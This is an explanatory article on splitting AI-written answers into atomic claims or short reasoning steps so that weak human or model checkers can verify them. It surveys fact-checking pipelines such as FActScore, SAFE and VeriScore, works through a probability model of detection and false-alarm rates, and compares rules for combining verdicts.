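# Splitting AI answers into atomic claims or short steps so that weak checkers can verify them

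## What does it mean to split an answer for a weak checker?

Splitting, or decomposition, means dividing an AI system's answer into small pieces so that a checker can judge each one separately. Researchers propose it for weak checkers, which are people or models that lack the knowledge, skill or time to have reliably produced the answer themselves. The AI model whose answer is being checked is the answerer. Someone who cannot tell whether a long medical answer is right may still be able to look up one number in it or follow one line of arithmetic. Splitting is meant to raise an answer's legibility, which is how well a checker can tell from the text whether the answer is correct.

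The disadvantage is now common. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online recruits with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on the same questions, which tested knowledge, reading long documents and detecting deception, among other things. On 952 test questions, the model's most frequent answer out of 20 attempts was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for individual people and 49.9% for a majority vote among them. These figures may overstate the disadvantage, because they measure how well people answer, and checking is often easier. However, the gap is probably wider against a leading model.

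Mathematics offers an extreme case of an answer split for a weak checker. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages and that people find it close to unreadable. Two mathematical organisations still confirmed it the next day, because it was written in Lean, a formal language whose checking program tests every inference against fixed rules and needs no insight into number theory. Answers about medicine or history are not written in such a language, so somebody has to decide how to divide them into pieces.

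### Where the idea comes from

Splitting answers into claims comes partly from earlier work on scoring summaries. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method, in which annotators compare several human summaries of the same news stories and mark the passages that share a meaning. In an example about the Lockerbie bombing, one content unit appears in all four summaries (two Libyans were accused of the bombing) and another appears in three (the indictment came in 1991). A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total possible for a summary with that many units. Nenkova and Passonneau made the units no bigger than a clause and deliberately did not define them in terms of meaning. They also treated the units as independent, although they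 noted that units typically depend on each other, as the date of an indictment depends on the indictment. Fact-checkers of AI text inherited these units, along with the lack of a semantic definition and the dependence between units.

The idea also comes from a proposal about supervising machines. Ought, a research organisation, gave the name factored cognition to breaking thought into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Its *Factored Cognition* page asks which questions would stay out of reach if you had 15 minutes to answer and could delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of which could have 100 assistants of its own. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method, iterated amplification, for tasks too large for one person to judge, such as choosing between two designs for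 a transit system. A person divides the question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path in a small network, and used a hand-written program to divide the questions. They wrote that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

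Iterated amplification divides a question before anyone has answered it, whereas checking starts from a finished answer or argument. Ought (2020) moved from dividing questions to checking answers in an experiment on film reviews. An expert who had read the whole review built a small tree of claims and quotations, and each judge rated one step of the tree without seeing the other steps.

### Claims and steps

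An invented answer about an invented medicine will serve as the running example:

"In a 2019 trial of 400 patients, drug D cut relapses by 30%. Because of this, the regulator approved it in 2021."

Suppose the answer has three faults. It gives the wrong figure for the reduction, which was actually 13%. It attributes the regulator's approval to the wrong trial. And it leaves out that the investigators stopped the 2019 trial early because patients suffered liver damage.

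A splitter (the answerer, the checker or a third model may play this part) could turn the answer into atomic claims. An atomic claim is a statement meant to carry one fact that can be true or false on its own:

1. A trial of drug D took place in 2019.
2. The 2019 trial of drug D had 400 patients.
3. Drug D cut relapses by 30% in the 2019 trial.
4. The regulator approved drug D in 2021.

A checker with the trial report will catch the wrong figure in claim 3. But it will miss the false link, because no claim on the list includes the words "because of this". *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a splitter rewrites "A because B" in a medical answer as separate claims, a checker can find each part plausible and miss that the connection fails. A more careful splitter would add a fifth claim, that the regulator approved drug D because of the 2019 trial. No splitter that works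 from the text alone can produce a claim about the liver damage.

The other kind of piece is a step, which is one short move in a chain of reasoning and relies on the moves before it. Suppose the answerer had shown how it arrived at 30%. Step 1: 86 of 200 patients on placebo relapsed, and 60 of 200 on drug D did. Step 2: that is 26 fewer. Step 3: 26 is 30% of 86. The arithmetic in steps 2 and 3 is sound, but step 1 is wrong. Only 69 patients on placebo relapsed, so there were 9 fewer relapses on drug D, a reduction of 13%.

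Papers differ on whether steps 2 and 3 count as correct. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) says that a step has an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but has a wrong premise, and a native error if it contains a miscalculation or a bad inference. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. The guidelines of *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics, count a step as incorrect if it rests in any way on an incorrect one. Those of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, are more lenient. A step that only restates an earlier error can still pass, but one that uses the error to advance the argument fails. Verdicts on single steps are called process labels, and labels from different collections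 may not mean the same thing.

Claims can go to different checkers in any order, but checking each one takes outside evidence. Nobody can judge claim 3, for example, without some record of the trial. To check a step, a checker needs the steps it depends on and often little else. Someone who knows no medicine can confirm step 3 with a calculator, but this only shows that the result follows if the premises are true. So steps suit a checker who can reason but lacks knowledge, as long as the chain starts from something the checker can look up. In practice, answers mix the two kinds. A factual text that says "because of this" contains a reasoning step, and even short factual statements depend on one another.

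### Four operations

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual scheme as three steps: decompose the text, evaluate the parts, and aggregate the results. It helps to count making each piece understandable as a fourth step, because it can go wrong in its own way even when a system does it at the same time as the splitting.

The splitter first has to decide what to check, since opinions and instructions are neither true nor false. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,907 sentences from Chinese answers and split only the 2,484 that stated facts.

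**Each piece should be understandable on its own.** Decontextualising a claim means rewriting it so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. Suppose an answer says of a 2019 trial that "Drug D cut relapses by 30%". The sentence is clear, but if a different trial found 30%, a checker will find that trial and accept the claim. Adding "in the 2019 trial" prevents this. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a similar test, in which missing context matters mainly when adding it would change the verdict. Too much context also causes problems. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a claim about a medal won by "Ann Jansson". The name alone may lead to the wrong person, and adding "the Swedish footballer" identifies her. Adding her date of birth and club as well gives the checker more to confirm,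 and fewer documents contain all of it. A step is made understandable by supplying its premises.

**Judge.** The checker needs a standard for judging each claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), whose fact-checking method many later systems follow, checks whether a chosen source such as Wikipedia supports the claim, rather than whether it is true. Ought's judges instead rated how likely a claim was to be true, given the quotations or assuming that the claims beneath it were true.

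**Combine.** An aggregation rule turns the verdicts on the pieces into a verdict on the whole. Min and colleagues take the share of supported claims:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

The drug D answer scores 3 out of 4, or 75%, when its claims are averaged. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, one bad step is enough to reject the whole answer, so it fails. Averaging makes sense for a biography, where a wrong birthplace doesn't make the list of films wrong, but it makes little sense for an argument, where one bad step can undermine the conclusion. Averaging also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong enrolment figure would lower the score as much as a wrong effect on relapses.

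No rule can make up for a claim that the splitter dropped. If we correct the 30% to 13%, the list of four claims passes under both rules, although the link is still false. If the list includes the fifth claim, which states the link, the score is 80% and the weakest-link rule rejects the answer.

### How small is "atomic"?

Min and colleagues call an atomic fact "a short sentence conveying one piece of information", which leaves open what counts as one piece. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has long been contentious and offer their own, drawing on the philosopher Bertrand Russell: "an indivisible minimal fact" that describes either a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. They add that such a claim should be indivisible, keep the original meaning, be verifiable and not depend on context. These requirements conflict. The phrase "In the 2019 trial"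 makes claim 3 independent of context but also adds a second fact to it.

Splitting also has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson start from the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim per state. Each of those claims can be split further, down to "California exists". They conclude that "the pursuit of atomicity lacks a clear endpoint" and leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good split.

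The choice of splitting method affects the score, so the score measures the splitter as well as the answerer. Wanner and colleagues ran six methods on the same AI-written biographies and found that the average number of claims supported by the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography. For drug D, a splitter that added "drug D exists" and "there is a regulator" would raise the score from 75% to 83% without any change to the answer.

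Researchers were still proposing different units in 2026. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) compare three ways to treat a sentence that puts the population of France at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One system splits it into three claims, the first of which gives the figure without the date or the exclusion. Another keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year causes a correct figure to be rejected with it. Their own system stores the figure as a core fact, attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers, and marks which part is wrong. Iqbal and colleagues instead group related clauses into larger "snippets"; their annotators merged 5,755 atomic claims from medical answers into 2,524. A snippet could hold drug D's trial result and its approval together and show how they are linked, but a "false" verdict on it would no longer show which part is wrong.

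### Measuring the checker and the split

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers, or wrong pieces, that the checker marks as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the checker marks as wrong. Either is easy to perfect alone: reject everything and no error escapes, accept everything and there are no false alarms. Balanced accuracy puts them together, as the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted:

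balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) ÷ 2

If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, a checker who accepts them all is right 80 times but has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss. A checker who marks 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 correct ones as wrong has a detection rate of 75%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. Terms vary between sources. Ought calls accepting a false claim a "false positive", which here is a missed error, not a false alarm.

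While these rates describe the checker, coverage describes the split. It is the share of an answer's errors that can still be seen in at least one piece. The four claims about drug D cover one of the three errors, and adding the fifth claim covers a second. Metropolitansky and Larson instead use "coverage" to mean capturing all the verifiable information in the source text. By their definition, the five claims would have full coverage, because the text never mentioned the liver damage.

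An omission is something needed to judge the answer that no piece states. The splitter may have dropped it, as with the link, or the answerer may never have written it. Ought's judges often overlooked missing evidence even with the relevant step in front of them. A score like that of Min and colleagues doesn't detect omissions, because it measures precision (how much of what is stated holds up) and not recall (how much of what matters is stated). They note that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts. An answerer that left out the liver damage would not lower its score under the average or the weakest-link rule.

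## When should checking the pieces beat checking the whole?

Checking an answer piece by piece makes each judgment easier but gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. A simple probability model shows when this trade-off favors checking the pieces. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

### Ten pieces, one error

Suppose that an answer splits into n pieces and that a wrong answer contains exactly one wrong piece. The checker flags a wrong piece with probability d (the detection rate per piece) and a correct piece with probability f (the false alarm rate per piece). The checker's mistakes on different pieces are independent, and it rejects the answer if it flags any piece.

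A correct answer survives only if the checker clears all n pieces, which happens with probability (1 − f)^n. So:

chance of rejecting a correct answer = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A wrong answer survives only if the checker misses the wrong piece and also clears the n − 1 correct ones:

chance of rejecting a wrong answer = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)^(n−1)

Suppose a checker that reads the whole answer catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.725. Given the answer in ten pieces, the same checker catches 90% of wrong pieces (d = 0.9) and rejects 5% of correct ones (f = 0.05). Both rates are much better, but each piece gives the checker another chance to reject a correct answer. It now rejects 93.7% of wrong answers and 40.1% of correct ones, so balanced accuracy rises only to 0.768.

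Out of 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, the whole-answer check catches 12 wrong answers and rejects 12 good ones. The piece-by-piece check catches about 19 and rejects about 32 good ones. The second result has higher balanced accuracy, but a user might still prefer the first. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, argue that accepting a wrong step is usually the worse mistake, because a system then builds on it, whereas after rejecting a correct step it can ask for another attempt. That holds if another attempt is easy to generate and someone has time to check it.

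### Coverage and the break-even point

So far we have assumed that the error is always visible in one of the pieces. Let c, the coverage, be the probability that it is. If splitting removes the error, all ten pieces look correct, and the checker rejects the answer only if it raises a false alarm, which has probability 0.401. At c = 0.7 the detection rate is 0.7 × 0.937 + 0.3 × 0.401 = 0.776, and balanced accuracy drops to about 0.69, which is lower than for checking the whole answer. The two methods are equally accurate at about c = 0.84.

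The algebra behind this is short. Balanced accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. For the whole-answer check that difference is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. For the pieces it simplifies to a product, so splitting wins when:

c × (d − f) × (1 − f)^(n−1) > 0.45

Each factor gives a condition:

- **The pieces must be much easier than the whole.** With f at 0.05 and full coverage, d has to exceed about 0.76. A checker who spots an error in a piece no more often than in the whole answer (0.60) ends up with a balanced accuracy of 0.67.
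- **False alarms per piece must be rare.** At f = 0.01, balanced accuracy is 0.91 and break-even coverage falls to 0.55. At f = 0.10, splitting loses even with full coverage. More pieces have a similar effect: with f = 0.05, splitting loses from 14 pieces on, unless the smaller pieces are also easier.
- **Coverage must be high.** A perfect checker still catches only a share c of the wrong answers.

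*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes a similar trade-off for automatic fact-checkers. These checkers are more accurate on simpler claims, but splitting and retrieval add noise.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tried a rule of this kind on mathematical proofs. An AI model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini's detection rate rose from about 66% with a single check to 82%, while its false alarm rate rose from 8% to 15%. Balanced accuracy rose from about 0.79 to 0.83. With up to six extra checks, the false alarm rate rose by only about one percentage point per extra check, less than one would expect from the model with ten pieces.

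Some of those apparent false alarms were real errors. When Huang and colleagues read 20 of GPT-5-mini's, they found 10 critical errors that the human graders had overlooked, 6 minor errors and 4 baseless complaints. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 were baseless. This difference matters because splitting is meant for weak checkers, and a rule that rejects an answer over one flag depends on that flag being right. Weaker models still tended to gain more from the method overall, though they also wrongly rejected more correct proofs.

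### Other aggregation rules

One way to reduce false alarms is to reject an answer only when at least two pieces are flagged. In the ten-piece example, this cuts false alarms from 40% to 9%, but it also cuts detection from 94% to 34%, because a single error usually produces a single flag. Balanced accuracy is 0.63. If wrong answers contain two visible errors instead of one, the two-flag rule works well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for rejecting at any flag.

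Checking a flagged piece again works better than ignoring the flag. Suppose the checker rejects an answer only if a piece fails twice, and the two checks are independent. The rates per piece become d = 0.81 and f = 0.0025, and balanced accuracy rises to 0.89 even when the answer has a single error. This adds little work, since a correct answer produces an average of 0.5 flags.

Voting is a poor way to find a single error. If the checker rejected an answer only when most pieces failed, an answer with one wrong piece in ten would almost always pass. A vote among repeated checks of a whole proof can also miss a subtle error, because each check may have less than an even chance of finding it. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting left performance almost unchanged.

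Many automatic checkers give each piece a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. The rules then differ in how much one low score counts. The table shows two hypothetical answers, each with ten pieces.

| Rule | All ten pieces score 0.95 | Nine score 0.95, one scores 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 | 0.87 |

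Taking the minimum score is equivalent to rejecting an answer when any piece is flagged, because the minimum falls below a threshold exactly when some piece's score does. Multiplying the scores also penalises length, since ten small doubts combine into a large one. With the arithmetic mean, one bad piece barely lowers the score, and the effect shrinks as the answer gets longer. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only 37%.

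Averaging over steps also makes good and bad models look more alike. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, the lowest-ranked model scored about 23% lower than the top model on the step average and about 52% lower under a stricter score. Adding penalties for format and for the first error brought the step-based scores closer to human judgments.

Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) chose the harmonic mean as a compromise in *WiCE*, a collection of Wikipedia sentences split into claims, because the minimum was "quite sensitive" to mistakes by the checker or the splitter. Hu and colleagues also use it, and accept a text if the result is above 0.5. This rule becomes more lenient as the number of pieces grows. One score of 0.10 among three pieces gives 0.25 and the text fails, but among ten pieces it gives 0.51 and the text passes.

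Experiments on reasoning steps find smaller differences between the rules for combining scores than the table might suggest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used step scores to pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each mathematics problem. Ranking attempts by the product of their step scores picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and ranking them by the minimum did so 77.6% of the time. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules and found that the maximum did badly, because one good step can give a bad argument a high score, while the arithmetic mean did slightly better than the minimum. It still uses the minimum by default, because one error invalidates a proof. These experiments rank many attempts at the same problem, so a rule can do well in them without being good at deciding whether to accept a single answer.

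For accept-or-reject decisions, the threshold may matter as much as the rule for combining scores. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which scores the actions of AI agents operating a computer, found that a product and a weighted sum performed alike once each had its own threshold.

The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores or taking the minimum is reasonable. Some systems instead estimate the probability of reaching the right final answer from that step, by having a model finish the solution many times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that these estimates depend on one another and reports that the last step's score alone worked better than the product or the minimum.

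There is less evidence for factual claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) used an AI model to combine the verdicts on the pieces and left a systematic comparison with fixed rules to future work. One known difficulty is that claims differ in importance. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) split political claims into yes-or-no questions and combined the answers. One claim got two yeses and two noes, which made it "half-true", but professional fact-checkers had rated it "barely true". The any-flag rule also ignores importance, so it rejects an answer for even a trivial error.

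### A fixed time budget

In the comparison above, the checker had as much time as they needed for each piece. Suppose instead that they have 20 minutes in total, or two minutes for each of ten pieces. If two minutes are enough to reach d = 0.9, nothing changes. But if a piece needs four minutes to reach 0.9 because the checker has to look up a source, two minutes might give only about 0.68 (assuming the checker catches the same share of the remaining errors in each minute). Balanced accuracy is then 0.70, below the 0.725 from spending the same 20 minutes on the whole answer.

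The checker could spend four minutes each on five randomly chosen pieces and skip the others. This does even worse, at 0.67, because half of the errors are now in the skipped pieces. Skipping pieces helps only if the checker can guess which ones are safe.

A better use of the budget is to examine closely only the answers that pass a quick check. In Huang and colleagues' method, a proof that fails the first reading never reaches the finer checks. They also let Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, revise its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in response to such checks. The solutions scored 13 points out of 42 without checking and 17 with repeated checks of the whole proof. Checking progressively smaller parts raised the score to 22 and used about a quarter less computation than the repeated checks. The test covered only six problems, but it suggests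 that splitting a proof can be a better use of a budget than rereading it whole.

### When mistakes go together

The model assumes that a checker's errors on different pieces are independent. In practice, a checker who misunderstands the topic or applies too strict a standard will flag many correct pieces of the same answer. Medical statisticians have studied the same problem with the "OR" rule, which classes a patient as ill if any of several diagnostic tests is positive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that this rule misclassifies fewer healthy people when false alarms are positively correlated than when they are independent. If the ten-piece checker's false alarms always occurred together, the checker would reject 5% of correct answers instead of 40%, and balanced accuracy would be 0.93. For two tests, *Bayesian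 Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the sum of the separate false alarm rates as the upper limit on the combined rate. By the same reasoning, the ten-piece checker would reject at most 50% of correct answers.

There is some evidence that false alarms cluster. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that AI models write to check the work of AI agents. Programs that rejected every test case of their task, good or bad, produced 88% to 96% of all false rejections. These false alarms cluster across answers to one task, not across the pieces of one answer, but they show that an average false alarm rate can mislead. A 5% rate could mean that every checker occasionally rejects correct work, or that one checker in twenty rejects everything. Testing each checker on an answer known to be correct would expose those that reject everything.

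Correlated misses, by contrast, do harm when an answer has more than one error. Suppose an answer has three visible errors and the checker catches each with probability d = 0.9. A checker whose misses are independent would miss all three in about one of every 1,000 such answers, whereas a checker with the same blind spot for all three would miss them in one of every ten.

Wrong pieces tend to appear together. In Kamoi and colleagues' development set, the cited sources supported 55.8% of the pieces and 33.0% of the whole sentences. Sentences had about three pieces on average, so if each piece were supported independently of the others, the sources would fully support only about 17% of sentences.

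Correlation also limits the value of a second look. If the second look at a flagged piece repeats the first, the gain from 0.77 to 0.89 disappears. By a standard formula that Emadi uses, W verdicts with correlation ρ between each pair are worth W ÷ (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, even 500 verdicts are worth about five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes, and that the best judge alone did better than the panel.

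Adding more checks cannot remove an error that none of the checkers can detect. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) calculates the minimum share of claims with undetected errors by multiplying the share of claims that are invalid by the share of those that fall in a blind spot common to all the checkers. If 20% of answers are wrong and splitting loses the error in 30% of those, then 6% of all answers contain an error that cannot be found by checking the pieces, however many checkers are used.

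### Chains of steps

If an error at step 3 of 10 spoils all later steps, most of the eight bad steps give the checker a poor chance of catching it, because the later ones can look fine on their own, as they did in the drug D arithmetic. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI judges often accept such a step by relying on the invalid one before it. The paper's remedy is to judge each step only on premises that have already passed. The method repeats the check, includes a doubtful step as a premise in a share of runs proportional to its score, and averages the results.

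On very long artificial chains, this improved error detection by 27.6 points on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. On PRMBench, a benchmark of faulty solution steps, the method scored lower than a judge reading the whole chain. The gap was slight with GPT-4o-mini as the checker (0.640 against 0.643) and larger with the smaller Qwen3-4B (0.636 against 0.675).

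However, the checker only has to find the first wrong step to reject an answer. Under Balcan and colleagues' definition, a verifier judges each step assuming the earlier ones are correct, and accepts the chain only if every step passes. If a chain has one original error, this is equivalent to the ten-piece model, and the checker has only one chance to catch the error.

Even if every step passes, the chain may not answer the question. Balcan and colleagues note that their definition does not certify progress towards solving the problem as stated. Suppose someone asks how much drug D reduces relapses in children, and the answerer uses the figures for adults. Each subtraction and percentage may be valid, and no step contains the mistake, so coverage of this error is zero. The splitter can restore coverage by adding a piece that states how the answerer interpreted the question. Even a checker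 who knows no medicine can compare that piece with the original question.

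## How does claim-by-claim fact-checking work?

Fact-checking systems for factual prose split it into claims, not steps. An AI model usually does both the splitting and the judging, and an encyclopedia or a search engine supplies the knowledge that the model lacks. This version of the drug D answer gives each stage something to do:

"Drug D is a welcome breakthrough. In a 2019 trial of 400 patients, it cut relapses by 30%. The regulator approved it two years later."

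### One passage through the pipeline

1. A program cuts the passage into sentences, and a model turns each sentence into claims. The second sentence becomes "A trial took place in 2019", "The trial had 400 patients" and "It cut relapses by 30%". Cutting can separate words that belong together. Metropolitansky and Larson mention the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a report of what a company did, depending on the line above the list.
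2. The model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. "It" becomes "drug D", and "two years later" becomes "in 2021". If the model guesses wrongly, it adds an error that the answerer never made.
3. The model drops whatever nobody can check, such as "a welcome breakthrough". If it drops too much, facts disappear too, along with any errors in them.
4. The system looks for evidence on each remaining claim. It may find nothing, or it may find a trial of another drug with a similar name.
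5. A model reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim. Here it should reject the 30%, because the trial report gives 13%. A careless judge might accept the figure just because the report discusses drug D and relapses.
6. A formula combines the verdicts. Three of the four claims hold, so the passage scores 75%.

Systems differ in the order of these stages, and some do the first three in a single request to the model.

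### FActScore and errors that cancel out

The score that Min and colleagues introduced with FActScore in 2023 is the share of claims that have support, also called factual precision. In symbols:

f(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ I(a)

Here y is one answer, A is the list of its atomic claims, and |A| is the number of claims. I(a) is 1 if the chosen source supports claim a and 0 if it does not, and Σ adds up these values over the list. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answered, so refusals do not count.

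The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions. Annotators first checked biographies of 183 people by hand, at about $4 per biography. When two annotators checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which model wrote it. ChatGPT scored 58.3% at the time.

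Min and colleagues then replaced the human checkers with a model that labels each claim true or false using five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. They tried several versions, and the best one for each answering model came within two percentage points of the human score.

A checker's average score can be close to the human score even when many of its verdicts on individual claims are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. On ChatGPT's biographies, tossing a coin for each claim would have missed the human score by only 8.3 points. A checker that used ChatGPT and retrieved passages was only slightly closer, missing by 6.8 points, but it was far better at identifying unsupported claims, with an F1 of 80.2 against 45.0 for random guessing. A checker built on a small open model came within 0.4 points of the human score but was worse than the ChatGPT checker at identifying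 unsupported claims, with an F1 of 70.5.

Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by the ChatGPT-based checker and found that most came from the search for evidence. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim, and in 17%, other passages distracted the model. The checker misjudged the right passage in only 3%. Some claims can't be checked against a passage alone. For example, to establish that an actor never appeared in a film, a checker may have to read the whole page.

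An "unsupported" claim can still be true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and could confirm three of them.

### SAFE and the F1@K score

FActScore does not penalise omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

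SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a system from 2024, tried to correct for this with a score called F1@K. It also replaced Wikipedia with Google searches, so that it could check answers on many more topics. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, set out the score as follows:

P(y) = S(y) ÷ |A|

R_K(y) = the smaller of S(y) ÷ K and 1

F1@K(y) = 2 × P(y) × R_K(y) ÷ (P(y) + R_K(y))

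S(y) is the number of supported claims in the answer y, and P(y) is the factual precision defined earlier. K is the number of supported claims a complete answer should contain, and the recall R_K(y) is the share of K that the answer reaches. If no claim is supported, the score is 0.

The drug D passage has three supported claims out of four. If K is 4, precision, recall and F1@K are all 0.75. If K is 10, recall drops to 0.3 and F1@K to 0.43 for the same passage. Real scores are also sensitive to K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for statements that AI models make up, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models in that comparison, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64.

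Somebody therefore has to choose K, the number of claims expected in a good answer. SAFE based K on the lengths that people prefer. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) instead set K in *VERISCORE* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so a model's score depends on which other models are tested. They acknowledge that F1@K favours long answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while a later version averaged about 9 sentences and scored 43.5.

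F1@K also doesn't measure how important each fact is. A few more facts about her brother could bring the biography of Mary I to full recall, even if it still didn't explain how she became queen.

Song and colleagues found several weaknesses in SAFE's splitting. It reused FActScore's instructions, which were written for biographies, and from other texts it extracted "claims" such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE's separate step for removing irrelevant claims also removed relevant ones. In five texts it discarded 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the discarded claims were relevant. One relevant claim it discarded gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in reply to a question about beautiful castles.

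Song and colleagues also point out that SAFE's developers tested its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies. SAFE's use of Google may matter less than expected, at least for questions about well-documented topics. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced the Google searches with Wikipedia to save money, and the resulting counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

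### Deciding what can be checked

Song and colleagues' own system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, fiction and opinions. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The model that extracts claims from a sentence is also given up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts the claims. VeriScore extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and about three per hundred sentences from short stories. Three people compared its claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

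A search may not settle a claim even when the claim is verifiable. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted about 3% and left 42% undecided. The three judges were fairly consistent, and were unanimous on 82% of the 50 claims that they all judged. An open model that Song and colleagues trained for the same task matched the human verdicts with an F1 of 84.1.

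VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported", and most of these verdicts mean only that the search did not settle the matter. When Song and colleagues looked further into 15 undecided claims, they confirmed one by reading the full web pages and found weak evidence against another by searching more. A user who treats every unsupported claim as an error may get many false alarms.

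Claims that connect two facts are particularly hard to check. One answer stated that winning a 1968 championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation, and splitting the claim further does not help. The phrase "because of this" in the drug D answer poses the same problem.

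Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) adds a test for ambiguity. A model first removes the parts of each sentence that cannot be checked. It then looks for words or grammar with more than one reading, and splits the sentence into claims only if most readers would agree on one reading. For example, a statement that AI has improved renewable energy and farming at two named companies may mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. If the context does not settle the question, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. This avoids checking something the answerer did not mean, but it also leaves any clear parts of the sentence unchecked. A weak checker would be better off if the system showed such sentences with a warning.

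Metropolitansky and Larson tested four splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. One of them, DnD, from *DNDSCORE* by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), writes every claim both with and without context. A model identified the details in each sentence and judged which ones the claims had captured.

| Splitter | Claims produced | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
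|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

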